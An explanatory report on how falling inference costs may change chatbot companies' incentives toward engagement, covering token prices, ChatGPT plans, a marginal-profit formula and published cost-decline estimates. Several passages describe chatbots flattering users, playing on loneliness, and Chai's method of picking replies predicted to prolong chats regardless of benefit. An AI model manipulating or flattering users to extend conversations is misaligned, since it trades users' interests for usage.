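# How falling inference costs change chatbot companies' incentives toward engagement

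## Background: what chatbots cost, how they earn money and what engagement means

A chatbot is a program that answers typed or spoken messages in ordinary language. The best known is ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI launched in November 2022. Its main rivals include Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. All of them run on large language models, which are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. Each message a user sends costs the company money, because running the model takes specialized chips and electricity. Social media companies, which earn most of their money by showing ads to people who keep scrolling, spend far less to show each extra post. This difference has led to a dispute about how hard chatbot companies will compete for people's time, and whether they will compete harder as computing gets cheaper.

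### What one more reply costs

Companies measure and price a model's work in tokens. A token is a unit of text, about three quarters of an English word, so a 300-word reply is roughly 400 tokens. Companies pay a great deal to train a model before anyone uses it, and that cost stays the same however many messages users send. Inference means running the trained model to produce a reply, and it happens for every message. The chips first process the user's text, then calculate the reply one token at a time. Each token takes another pass through the network, so a reply twice as long needs about twice as many passes.

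Marginal cost is what the company spends to serve one more message. It excludes training, salaries and everything else the company would pay for anyway. Showing a social media post to one more person costs close to nothing, because another user wrote it for free and the company already stores it. The company only has to select the post and send a copy, which takes a tiny amount of computation and, for video, bandwidth. A chatbot company can rarely reuse a reply this way, because hardly anyone else has asked the same question in the same words after the same conversation.

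List prices give a rough idea of what a chatbot's answers cost. OpenAI sells other firms access to its models through an API, an interface that lets their software call the model. Sacra's *OpenAI*, a research profile of the company, gives the October 2026 prices for GPT-6.1 Sol as $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. The smaller GPT-6 Luna costs a twentieth as much. At those rates, a 100-token question with a 400-token answer costs about 0.4 cents on Sol and 0.02 cents on Luna. OpenAI's own cost may be lower than the price it charges outside customers, so these figures show only the order of magnitude.

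A long conversation costs more than the same number of separate exchanges because the model has no memory of the conversation beyond the text it receives, so the software resends the earlier text with each new message. If a user and a chatbot go through twenty exchanges of the size just described, the model takes in 9,600 tokens before answering the last message. The whole conversation costs about 27 cents at Sol's prices, some 65 times the price of a single exchange. Caching removes most of the excess by storing the results of earlier processing so that the chips need not repeat it. Sacra lists cached input on Sol at $0.10 per million tokens. If all the earlier text qualifies for that rate, the twenty exchanges cost about 9 cents, close to twenty times the price of one.

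The cost of a message also varies, and a request for a researched report can cost far more to answer than a greeting. OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*, a help page for its most expensive individual plans, lists the factors that make similar tasks use different amounts of a subscriber's allowance: the model, the amount of earlier text, how much the model reasons before answering, its use of tools and searches, caching, and speed.

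These small amounts matter because chatbots handle so many messages. ChatGPT's users were sending more than 3 billion a day by August 2025, according to Newsio's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to hit 700 million weekly users* (2025). At that volume, a tenth of a cent per message would come to more than $1 billion a year. Sacra puts OpenAI's inference costs across all its products at $8.4 billion for 2025, projected to rise to $14.1 billion in 2026 despite a steep fall in the price of a token.

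### How a chatbot earns money

Under a flat-rate subscription, the customer pays a fixed monthly fee, so the company earns the same from a subscriber who writes twice a month as from one who writes all day. To protect itself against heavy use, the company usually sets a usage limit, a cap on messages or computing power within the plan. Under metered pricing, customers pay for the tokens or credits they use, so revenue rises with use. Advertising brings in money when people see an ad, click on it or buy something afterwards. Ad revenue depends partly on the ad load, the share of replies (or of time) that carries advertising.

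A conversation can also be valuable to the company without earning money itself. It may supply text for training the next model, or information for personalizing later answers and choosing ads. Its data value is what it is worth for those purposes. A conversation may also lead the user to something else the company sells. Google and Meta, which run chatbots alongside much larger advertising businesses, have more such products to support than a company that sells little besides its models.

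OpenAI draws on all of these. The table lists ChatGPT's plans and their US prices. The prices for individual plans and the standard business price come from CostBench's *All ChatGPT Plans & Pricing*, a price tracker that last checked them on October 10, 2026. The premium business seat price comes from Sacra.

| Plan | Price per month | Use allowed | Ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | Limited messages, uploads and images | Yes |
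| Go | $8 | More of each than Free | Yes |
| Plus | $20 | Higher limits and stronger reasoning models | No |
| Pro | $100, $200 or $500 | The largest allowances for individuals | No |
| Business | $20–25 per user; premium seats $100–125 | An allowance per seat, with credits for sale beyond it | No |
| Enterprise | Negotiated | Depends on the contract | No |

Go is OpenAI's newest low-priced plan for ChatGPT. OpenAI brought it to the US and most other markets in January 2026 and promised ten times as many messages as on the free plan, according to *Introducing ChatGPT Go*. Go users pay a subscription and may also see ads, so OpenAI can earn money from the same user in two ways. OpenAI may also use conversations on the free plan for training, though users can opt out, according to its *Pricing* page.

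The more expensive plans charge a flat fee but also meter usage. On the Pro plans, the Fast setting uses up the included allowance at 2.5 times the standard rate. Ultrafast, which OpenAI offers only on the $500 plan, uses it up at eight times the standard rate. Once the allowance runs out, subscribers can buy credits to keep using Codex (OpenAI's programming tool), ChatGPT Work (which carries out multi-step office tasks) and OpenAI's add-ins for Word, Excel and PowerPoint.

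Ordinary chat is not on that list, so a subscriber who reaches the cap on a chat model can wait for it to reset or switch to another model, but cannot pay for more messages. Most worries about engagement are about ordinary chat, and there an extra message within a plan brings OpenAI no extra fee. Anything OpenAI earns from that message has to come from an ad, a renewed subscription, or the data.

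Most users don't pay for a subscription. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), published on September 29, put ChatGPT's audience at 1.2 billion weekly users. The figure was about 700 million in August 2025 and, according to CTV News' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 900 million in late February 2026. In early December OpenAI told reporters that ChatGPT had more than 100 million paying subscribers, including both individuals and business accounts. That is roughly one weekly user in twelve, according to Faisal (2026) in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*.

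The 1.2 billion figure may count some people more than once. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* traces this doubt to a footnote in *How People Use ChatGPT*, a September 2025 study by OpenAI and academic researchers. According to the footnote, OpenAI counted signed-in users by account and everyone else by cookies, small files that websites store in a browser. A person with two accounts counts twice, and so may someone who clears their cookies and comes back. It is unclear whether OpenAI still counts in exactly this way, and there is no reliable public estimate of the number of distinct people.

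### Three measures of engagement

Engagement is how much people use a product. Three measures of chatbot engagement are worth separating because they affect the company's costs differently and can move in opposite directions.

The number of messages per visit tracks inference cost most closely, since every message triggers a new reply. Time spent is the measure closest to revenue on a social media feed, where more scrolling makes room for more ads. It is less closely tied to a chatbot's costs, because someone who spends ten minutes reading a long answer uses almost no computing power while reading. Return visits measure how often people come back, and their long-run counterpart is retention, the share of users still using or paying for the product after a given time. A return visit with one short question and one short answer can cost very little to serve and still be valuable to a company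 that relies on subscriptions, because people who keep coming back have a reason to renew.

For example, someone who needs a spreadsheet formula might get a working one from a good chatbot after one message and perhaps a minute. With a bad chatbot, the same person might need six messages and much more time. The bad chatbot scores higher on messages per visit, but the person who gets a working formula on the first attempt is more likely to come back the next week.

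Published figures rarely make it possible to separate the three. Weekly user counts measure return visits only crudely, because they count a person who asked one question on Tuesday the same as a person who talked to the chatbot for three hours every night. Dividing the August 2025 message count by the weekly users of the same month gives about 30 messages per user per week. That average could reflect users asking a single question several times a day, or a small group talking at great length while most people hardly write at all, and the second pattern would raise very different concerns from the first.

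Engagement is also not the same as income. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO*, relays Bloomberg's account of a December 2026 memo in which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told employees to put revenue ahead of weekly users. Brockman called user counts "proxy metrics" that "require a second step to turn into revenue". 凤凰网's *OpenAI冲刺IPO* (2026), a Chinese report on the same memo, adds his remark that the more efficiently OpenAI uses computing power, the more of it the company can put towards earning money. On that view, the cost of a reply includes the money the same chips could have earned doing something else. OpenAI still plans to increase weekly users, according to a person familiar with the matter whom both reports cite through Bloomberg.

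### Useful products and engagement-maximizing design

A useful product scores well on these measures without anyone trying to inflate them. People open a map app often because they often need directions. A student working through a chemistry course with a chatbot may use it daily, spend whole evenings on it and send it hundreds of messages, and be better off for it. High engagement alone is therefore weak evidence that a company has done anything wrong.

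Critics of social media, and people who worry that chatbots will go the same way, are concerned more narrowly with engagement-maximizing design, which means design choices made to raise use whether or not the extra use helps the user. A chatbot company could program its product to send notifications that play on loneliness, or to ask a new question every time a user says goodbye. It could also let a model flatter people because flattered people stay longer. (Sycophancy is researchers' term for the tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests.) A company also makes this kind of choice if it tests two versions of a model and releases whichever keeps people talking longer, without checking whether they benefited, even if no engineer wrote anything manipulative.

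The definition depends on the reason for a choice, which makes it hard for outsiders to apply. Many features could fall on either side of it. A chatbot that asks which country a person lives in before answering a tax question makes the conversation longer but improves the answer. Offering a fifth version of a birthday poem to someone who was happy with the second may only make the conversation longer. Both appear in the statistics as one more message, so telling them apart takes other evidence, such as a company's internal targets, the results of its experiments, or what it did after learning that a popular feature was bad for people.

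### The argument about cost

The argument linking engagement to the price of computing is that each extra reply costs a chatbot company money, so the company has a reason not to stretch conversations beyond the point where they help the user. Social media firms lack this reason. By this argument, the reason weakens as computing gets cheaper, and chatbot companies will then pursue attention for its own sake, as social media firms have done.

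## The profit or loss from one more message

Whether a company gains from a longer conversation depends on what the extra messages bring in as well as on what they cost. A short formula sets the two side by side. It is a simple illustration, not a published model:

extra profit = a + d + V·r − c

Here a is the ad revenue from one more message and d is its data value. V is the future profit the company expects from a user who stays, and r is how much the message raises the chance that the user does stay. The last term, c, is the marginal cost of serving the message. If a user who stays is worth $10 and the message raises the chance of staying by one in a thousand, V·r comes to one cent. A flat subscription fee enters only through V, because a subscriber who stays keeps paying it. (Metered pricing would need another term, for what the user pays per message.)

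When c falls by a tenth of a cent and nothing else changes, the profit from an extra message rises by a tenth of a cent. So cheaper computing always raises the return to engagement, but the return may still be negative. A company that was losing 0.5 cents on each extra message now loses 0.4 cents, and still has no reason to encourage more of them. Extra messages become profitable only when c drops below a + d + V·r. If that sum is negative because extra messages annoy people enough to drive them away, no fall in cost can make those messages profitable.

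The value of r varies widely from one message to the next, so a company may want people to visit more often but keep each visit short. The table shows this with invented figures, all in cents. Each message earns 0.1 cents from ads and has no data value.

| Message | V·r | Profit if c is 0.5 | Profit if c is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First message of an additional visit | 1.0 | +0.6 | +1.0 |
| Tenth message of a pleasant chat | 0.1 | −0.3 | +0.1 |
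| Third attempt to get a working answer | −0.2 | −0.6 | −0.2 |

At the higher cost, the company does best if the user gets a quick answer and comes back tomorrow. At the lower cost, it also gains from the tenth message, so it no longer has a financial reason to keep the chat short. The repeated attempt loses money at either cost, so cheaper computing doesn't make bad answers profitable, at least where users notice them and can go elsewhere.

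### A free user who costs $5 a year

Real figures for these terms are scarce, but two are available for ChatGPT. A free user costs OpenAI about $5 a year and brings in about $1 in advertising, according to Frankfurt School of Finance & Management's *ChatGPT advertising delivers more than six times less value for money* (2026), which summarizes a study by the marketing researchers Christian Schulze and Maximilian Kaiser. The $5 covers only inference, according to Rijo's *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads* (2026).

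Suppose this user sends 1,000 messages a year, and each one costs OpenAI 0.5 cents and earns it 0.1 cents. If we ignore the value of data and retention, OpenAI loses 0.4 cents per message, and the cost has to fall fivefold for it to break even. In September 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate a fivefold fall takes ln 5 ÷ ln 13 = 0.63 years, or about seven and a half months. If costs fell only threefold a year, it would take nearly eighteen months.

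The figure of 1,000 messages a year is a guess, but it affects only the amounts in cents, not the waiting time. With 2,000 messages, the cost and the ad revenue per message would both halve, so the cost would still be five times the revenue. ChatGPT's August 2025 average of about 30 messages per user per week comes to roughly 1,600 a year, at which a message would cost about a third of a cent. *ChatGPT's Free Ride Is Over* (Harvey, 2026) gives the same figure for a question to ChatGPT.

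A more serious weakness is that the example treats the next message as an average one. Late in a long conversation, the model has to process more earlier text, so a message can cost more than 0.5 cents. It may also earn less than 0.1 cents if the user has already seen an ad or has moved on to a topic no advertiser would pay for. Long sessions would then take more than seven and a half months to break even.

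### When the assumptions change

The calculation also holds revenue, reply length and model quality fixed, but OpenAI expects its revenue to rise. Its projections for 2030 imply about $40 in advertising per free user, according to Rijo. Spread over 1,000 messages, that is 4 cents each, eight times today's cost of a reply. Ads would then cover the cost of long conversations even if computing never got cheaper.

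Revenue could also fall. Schulze and Kaiser calculate that a click on a ChatGPT ad is worth about $0.26 to an advertiser, based on the return on Google search ads. The largest publicly known account paid $1.72 per click. If the price fell to $0.26 and nothing else changed, the $1 in revenue would shrink to about 15 cents. Costs would have to fall 33-fold to reach 15 cents, which would take more than sixteen months at the 13-fold rate.

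Longer replies can use up the savings from cheaper tokens. Rijo's *Explaining inference cost* (2026) prices a request with a 2,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer at about 0.9 cents on Gemini 4 Argon, one of Google's models. If the model also produces 10,000 tokens of hidden reasoning, the price rises to roughly 11 cents. That twelvefold increase almost cancels a year of 13-fold decline. These are list prices, which may differ from the company's own costs, but the extra tokens require more computing either way.

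The 13-fold figure also describes the cost of a fixed level of performance. If a company gives free users a better model every time prices drop, its cost per message may hardly fall. Companies don't always do this. Rijo also reports that on October 9, 2026, Google restricted free Gemini accounts to its Flash-Lite model and kept the more expensive Flash and Pro models for paying users.

Perhaps the least realistic assumption is that every message earns the same ad revenue. OpenAI shows ads below an answer when it has a relevant product or service to advertise, and someone talking about a bad day at work may not want to buy anything. Suppose only 100 of the 1,000 messages earn money. Each of those earns 1 cent and costs half a cent, so OpenAI already profits from them. The other 900 lose half a cent each, and ads alone can never make those messages profitable, because they earn nothing and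 always cost something. OpenAI would then want more questions about hotels and running shoes, and small talk would be worth prolonging only for its data or because it brings people back.

The effect on retention covers the 0.4-cent loss in the worked example only if V·r is at least 0.4 cents. If a user who stays is worth $10, one extra message in 2,500 would have to keep someone who would otherwise have left. An effect that small is plausible but very hard for an outsider to measure, so whether the company expects to profit from an extra message depends largely on its own estimates of V and r.

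V also depends on c. A free user who loses the company $4 a year is worth keeping only if the company expects that user to subscribe later, see more valuable ads or become cheaper to serve. A fall in computing costs therefore both cuts the loss on today's message and raises the profit from a user who is still there next year.

Finally, c may not follow the price of a token. In Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute*, the analyst Ben Thompson argues that AI companies will run their chips at full capacity anyway, so the cost that matters is what else those chips could have done. On this view, ChatGPT's free users are expensive because they take up computing power that businesses would pay for, and they stay expensive until advertising revenue catches up. OpenAI's December memo about revenue uses the same reasoning. If business demand grows faster than the supply of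 chips, c can rise even while each reply takes less computation. Thompson expects this to affect Meta least, because it has no cloud or enterprise business competing for its chips and already has a huge advertising operation. Meta's c would then be lower than OpenAI's for the same reply.

The formula also doesn't account for the company's ability to change several things at once, which some published models include. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) models a company that chooses quality, ads and subscription prices together, and *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (2026) compares keeping a user on the free plan with moving them to a paid one.

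### Who makes the argument about cost

The argument that cost restrains chatbot companies has several versions, which don't all rely on the same term of the formula. In *The Enshittification of AI Chatbots*, David Shapiro, writing as daveshap, contrasts chatbots with social media, where posts are nearly free. He thinks even paying chatbot customers don't cover the cost of their replies. He therefore expects constant pressure to spend less computing on each query, which could lead companies to shorten reasoning and give thinner answers without trying to keep conversations short. Shapiro also thinks these companies are trying to get users addicted, so he evidently doesn't regard cost as much of a safeguard.

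In a blog post about chatbots sold for a flat $20 a month, Korga comes closer to a claim about engagement. A longer session uses more tokens, electricity and cooling, while the fee stays the same. If the session is long because the user has to check and correct the answers, the user loses trust and may cancel. In the formula, a is zero, r is negative and c is positive, so every extra message loses money. Korga therefore needs another explanation for why chatbots are so wordy, and blames training models on human judgments of their replies.

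Parmy Olson emphasizes how companies earn their money. In an August 2025 column in The Japan Times, she credited subscriptions with keeping chatbots useful and predicted that advertising would start a new chapter of the attention economy. She thought designers might make chatbots more flattering, have them ask personal questions to prolong conversations, or even cultivate emotional attachments. This requires an increase in *a* but not cheaper computing.

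The prediction that restraint will fade as costs fall also depends on a forecast of those costs, and analysts have disagreed about it. In January 2025 Doug O'Laughlin, whose newsletter Fabricated Knowledge covers the chip industry, wrote that "marginal costs now exist again". He was referring to reasoning models, which use far more computing per answer, and he thought they had ended internet companies' ability to add users almost for free. Nathan Lambert replied in Interconnects' *Where inference-time scaling pushes the market for AI companies* that this would hold only if every query needed the extra reasoning and the extra reasoning added no matching value. He expected the cost of ordinary ChatGPT queries to fall extremely close to zero and advertising to make the service extremely profitable. Lambert was describing a good business and was not warning about harm, but anyone who accepts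 both Korga's account of the present and Lambert's forecast should expect companies to lose their financial reason for keeping conversations short.

### Losing money to win users

The main objection is that a company may want more messages even if it loses money on each one. Young technology companies often accept losses for years while they gather users. If chatbot companies do the same, cost hasn't been restraining them, and cheaper computing will change less than the argument implies.

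Chatbot companies have accepted large losses. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that the company was losing money on its $200-a-month Pro plan because subscribers used it more than expected. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) attributes AI companies' low prices to fierce competition and reports a projection that OpenAI would burn $14 billion in 2026, up from $8 to 9 billion the year before. In August 2026, OpenAI stopped limiting how many text messages free accounts could send (Bonifacic, *OpenAI will no longer limit how many texts free accounts can send*, 2026), though CostBench still listed free messages as limited in October, so some caps may remain. A yearly loss of $4 on each of the roughly 1.1 billion users who don't pay comes to more than $4 billion.

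In the formula, a company like this has a large V because it expects users to become profitable later or fears losing them to a rival for good. V·r can then exceed c even when the company loses money that year. Google, Meta and OpenAI can also run character chat, in which users talk to fictional personalities, as a loss leader for their other products, according to Sacra's *Incumbents Bundle Character Chat*. Character.AI has to pay its inference bills from a much smaller revenue base.

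The objection is more convincing for return visits than for long sessions. A user's first few good answers may well determine whether they stay with ChatGPT or switch to Gemini, but the fortieth message of an evening probably has very little effect on that choice. A company can therefore be desperate to grow and still have no interest in paying for that message.

Companies also seem to ration what costs them most. When OpenAI lifted its limits on text chat, it kept them on voice and image generation. Falling costs may also explain the timing. A week earlier, on July 30, OpenAI had cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, a small model, by 80%, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI reaches one billion active users as it cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). If OpenAI's own costs had fallen by a similar amount, text had become cheap enough to give away. But competition for users could have led to the same decision,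 and the two explanations are hard to separate from outside the company.

Companies can also become unwilling to lose money. OpenAI's December memo suggests that its leaders now place less weight on profits that might be years away. That would lower V and restore some of the restraint that growth had removed.

### Features that become affordable

Falling costs also lead companies to release or stop rationing features that make people use a chatbot more but take a lot of computing. The break-even calculation leaves out this effect. Such a feature pays for itself when the increase in V·r, plus any extra ad revenue or data value, exceeds the increase in c.

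A chatbot that remembers a user's job, children and worries is more pleasant to come back to and harder to leave. To use those memories, the software has to include them in the text the model processes. Adding 5,000 tokens of personal history to a message costs one cent at the uncached price of GPT-6.1 Sol, which is twice the cost of a whole message in the worked example. On GPT-6 Luna, it costs 0.05 cents.

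ChatGPT Pulse, which OpenAI launched in September 2025, uses memory to bring people back each morning. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) describes how it does research overnight, drawing on the user's past chats, and presents the results the next day as a set of cards. OpenAI therefore pays for the computing before the user has opened anything. Shortly before the launch, Altman said that some new features would go only to Pro subscribers at first "because of the associated costs" (BGR, *Sam Altman Teases Mysterious But Expensive ChatGPT Features Coming Soon*). Pulse was one of them, and Storyboard18's *OpenAI launches 'Pulse' to turn ChatGPT from reactive to proactive* (2025) links its wider release to making it more efficient. The design encourages a daily visit but not a long one. The set of cards is finite, and OpenAI says it doesn't mean to keep people scrolling.

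*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes a method from the companion app Chai that is aimed much more directly at engagement. The chatbot wrote several replies to each message, and the user saw only the one that a second, smaller model predicted would be most engaging. The smaller model was trained on whether people kept talking, asked for a different reply or gave a high star rating, not on whether the conversation did them any good. In live tests, the method made conversations up to 70% longer and raised retention by more than 30%.

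Writing four replies and discarding three, as Chai did in some of its experiments, takes about four times as much computing as writing one. If the conversation also grows by 70%, its total cost rises nearly sevenfold. At 0.5 cents a reply, the three discarded ones cost 1.5 cents per message. With a V of $10, the better reply would have to raise the chance that the user stays by about one in 670 to cover that cost. After a single 13-fold fall in costs, an increase of about one in 8,700 would be enough. Chai could afford the method as early as 2023 because its chatbot ran on a small model, with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). Cheaper computing lets other companies use the method with much better models. A company that spends its savings this way may pay as much per message as before, so a steady inference bill wouldn't be evidence that cost still limited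 its efforts to increase engagement.

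## What an answer costs to serve and how fast that is falling

According to the cost argument, c is the term in the formula that should shrink. Companies rarely publish c, so most estimates start from list prices, which are public.

### List prices since GPT-4

The table gives OpenAI's prices per million tokens and the resulting cost of the earlier example, a 100-token question with a 400-token answer. UsagePricing (2026), a price tracker, recorded the prices of GPT-4o through GPT-5.4 in March 2026, so the GPT-4o price is lower than it was at launch. The prices of GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra come from an OpenAI rate card, and that of GPT-6 Luna comes from Yotta Labs (2026). For comparison, the last row shows a cheap rival from the Chinese company DeepSeek, at the peak-hours rate quoted in *Can AI Scientists Coordinate at Runtime?* (2026).

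| Model | Released | Input | Output | One short answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $30.00 | $60.00 | 2.7 cents |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | $2.50 | $10.00 | 0.43 cents |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | $2.00 | $8.00 | 0.34 cents |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | $1.25 | $10.00 | 0.41 cents |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | $1.75 | $14.00 | 0.58 cents |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | $2.50 | $15.00 | 0.63 cents |
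| GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | $5.00 | $30.00 | 1.25 cents |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Mid-2026 | $4.00 | $20.00 | 0.84 cents |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | $10.00 | $50.00 | 2.1 cents |
| GPT-6 Sol | September 2026 | $2.00 | $10.00 | 0.42 cents |
| GPT-6 Luna | September 2026 | $0.10 | $0.50 | 0.02 cents |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2026 | $1.32 | $3.96 | 0.17 cents |

A short answer from GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable model at its release, costs nearly as much as one from GPT-4 did in 2023. The same answer from GPT-6 Luna costs about 1/130 as much as GPT-4's. How much cheaper AI has become therefore depends on whether the buyer wants the best model or one that is good enough. EconoTimes' *Epoch AI Data Show a 99.5% Drop in Prices* (2026) compares the cheapest models that score at least 86 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. GPT-4 scored about that at launch. By February 2025, the price of such models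 had fallen 99.5% in under two years.

Web search is a useful comparison because advertising has funded it for decades. In February 2023 John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company, said an exchange with a language model probably cost about ten times as much as a keyword search. Morgan Stanley put the cost of a Google search in 2022 at roughly a fifth of a cent (Rijo reports both). Together, these estimates put a chatbot exchange at about 2 cents, close to GPT-4's list price. A short answer from GPT-6 Luna now sells for a tenth of Morgan Stanley's estimate for a search.

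### Why the price is not the cost

A company can sell tokens below cost to win customers, or above cost to recover what it spent on training. The table lists a promotional price for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI promised to keep only until November 21, 2026, according to eesel AI's *GPT-6 Astra pricing* (2026). OpenAI also sells GPT-6 Astra at three prices at once, charging developers half the standard rate if they can wait for answers and double the standard rate if they need them quickly (CloudZero, 2026).

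Competition can push prices down even when costs don't change. *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds that prices fell much less for openly licensed models, which any firm may download and host, than for all models taken together. Hosts of open models compete mainly on price, so their profit margins were probably thin to begin with, and shrinking margins may explain part of the steeper fall in the prices of other models.

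*The Reasoning Tax* (Wani, Dholakia and Ellison, 2026) calculates the cost of owning and running a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips. Buying, powering, cooling and maintaining it for five years costs $1.013 million, or about 0.63 cents per second of operation. Dividing that by the number of tokens the server produces each second gives the cost per token. At 10,000 tokens a second (a round number chosen for illustration), a million tokens would cost 63 cents. At a third of that output, they would cost $1.90, because the owner pays nearly as much for an idle server as for a busy one.

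In August 2025, Google published a rare measurement of this overhead. It reported that the median text prompt to its Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity, including idle machines, ordinary processors and cooling. The active AI chips accounted for only 0.10 watt-hours.

### How Epoch AI measures a 13-fold fall

The 13-fold figure in the break-even calculation comes from Roodman and Bye (2026), *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. They took five benchmarks (standard tests) in mathematics, the hard sciences and games of skill, fixed a score on each, and looked for the cheapest way to reach it at different dates. They measure the cost of answering a question, which falls both when tokens get cheaper and when a model needs fewer of them.

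Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026) includes an example from GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% at an average cost of 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents, about 725 times less. Across all the report's benchmarks, the cost fell by about 47% a quarter from 2023. At that rate, about 8% of the original cost (0.53⁴) is left after a year.

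The rate varies by task, from 7-fold a year on some game puzzles to 19-fold on some mathematics. It also slows over time, from 75-fold a year when models first reach a given score to 4.7-fold two years later. Models have been able to hold an ordinary conversation for years, so the slower rate is probably a better guide to the cost of small talk. At that rate, the cost of an average free message would take just over a year to fall fivefold, which is what OpenAI needs to break even on it. At 13-fold a year, it would take seven and a half months.

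Roodman and Bye call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what people pay. Answering a multiple-choice chemistry question is very different from chatting for an evening, and the measure assumes that buyers always switch to the cheapest adequate model. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) points out that the measure doesn't track the average price of AI products and that progress can be uneven. The cost of a given score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, changed little between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply. Nils Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, pointed out that AI companies have been selling at a loss with investors' money, so part of the fall may be a growing subsidy.

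*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds a much smaller decline. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models and estimated how the price of a token changed for a given level of capability. It fell about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. The average price of the models on sale rose slightly over the same period, so buyers gained entirely by getting better models for similar money. The capability-adjusted price did not fall in the first seven months of 2026.

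These results can both be right. Epoch follows the cheapest model that passes a fixed test and counts how many tokens it uses, while Zhu follows the price per token of the typical model on sale. Zhu also tried to estimate the cost of a completed task, but concluded that the data were insufficient to determine whether it had fallen or to test Epoch's result. The difference matters a lot for the argument about engagement, because at 40% a year, a fivefold fall takes more than three years. OpenAI's costs should behave more like Epoch's series if it keeps moving free users to the cheapest model that satisfies them, and more like Zhu's if it keeps giving them better models.

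Other estimates for fixed performance don't narrow the range much. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall at a factor of five to ten a year. In an earlier study, Epoch AI found declines by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level of performance, and cautioned that the fastest declines were recent and might not last.

### Where the savings come from

To produce one token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) therefore measures inference costs in dollars per petabyte of data moved. With batching, the chip can read the parameters once and compute the next token for, say, 50 users, which makes each token far cheaper than one computed alone. The saving has a limit because each user's conversation also takes up memory.

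Newer chips have faster memory and better connections to one another, which inference needs as much as calculating speed. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 estimate that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

Other savings come from software. Quantization stores each parameter with less precision, so the chip has less data to read. A mixture-of-experts model uses only part of its network for each token. Distillation trains a small model to imitate a large one, and the developer can then use the small model for routine questions. Caching also helps, and OpenAI charges a tenth of the normal input price for cached text on GPT-6 Sol.

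Developers have also trained models to reason more briefly. OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025. GPT-5.2 used about 5 million to reach the same score in December, according to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, but the total cost still fell roughly threefold in eight months.

### What makes answers more expensive

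Hidden reasoning can cost more than the visible answer. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it replies, and developers pay for those steps as output. The steps made up a median of 94.7% of the inference cost in the reasoning runs that Wani and colleagues examined. *The Embedder's Dilemma* (2026), which used different tasks, found shares between 28% and 81%. Both studies used test questions, and an ordinary chat probably needs less reasoning. More reasoning also doesn't always help much. Raising GPT-5.5's effort from high to extra high improved its score on GPQA Diamond by only 0.3 percentage points.

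Longer context also raises the cost. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a maximum input of 922,000 tokens. At the standard rate, an input that long would cost $9.22 before any output, but CloudZero notes that OpenAI reprices the whole request once the input passes 272,000 tokens.

Agents call a model repeatedly as they work through a task in several steps, sometimes using tools. *Not All Tokens Are Equal* (2026) compared their token use with an estimate for a single call. On school arithmetic, agents used 1.3 to 1.4 times as many tokens. On questions that require combining facts from several sources, they used 2.9 times as many with the largest model and 4.25 times as many with the smallest. The smallest model got only 21.4% of those questions right, so it was not good value despite its low price per token.

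Pictures and speech cost more than short text. OpenAI charges about $30 per million tokens of image output, so a 1,000-token picture would cost 3 cents, as much as seven short answers from GPT-6 Sol. A reply in a live voice conversation has to start almost at once, which leaves the company less time to group requests into batches.

Companies also spend their savings on better models, as the rising prices from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra suggest. According to CloudZero, Greg Brockman said at Astra's launch that "Pricing tokens doesn't make any sense" and told buyers to look at the price of a completed task. That measure is reasonable for a programming job that a better model can finish in fewer attempts, but it doesn't suit a casual conversation, which has no task to complete.

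These additions can outweigh a large fall in the price of a token. When OpenAI replaced GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Sol, it halved the price of input, cached input and output. The next table compares a conversation of ten short exchanges before and after that change. It assumes that all earlier text qualifies for the cached rate. The newer version of the product also reasons for 1,000 tokens before each answer, includes 5,000 tokens of personal history with every message, and reads 10,000 tokens of web pages once.

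| Part of the conversation | At GPT-5.6 Sol prices | At GPT-6 Sol prices |
|---|---|---|
| Ten questions and answers | 9.3 cents | 4.7 cents |
| Hidden reasoning | None | 10.0 cents |
| Personal history | None | 1.9 cents |
| Web pages | None | 2.0 cents |
| Total | 9.3 cents | 18.6 cents |

Every token costs half as much as before, but the conversation costs twice as much. More than half of the new total is reasoning.

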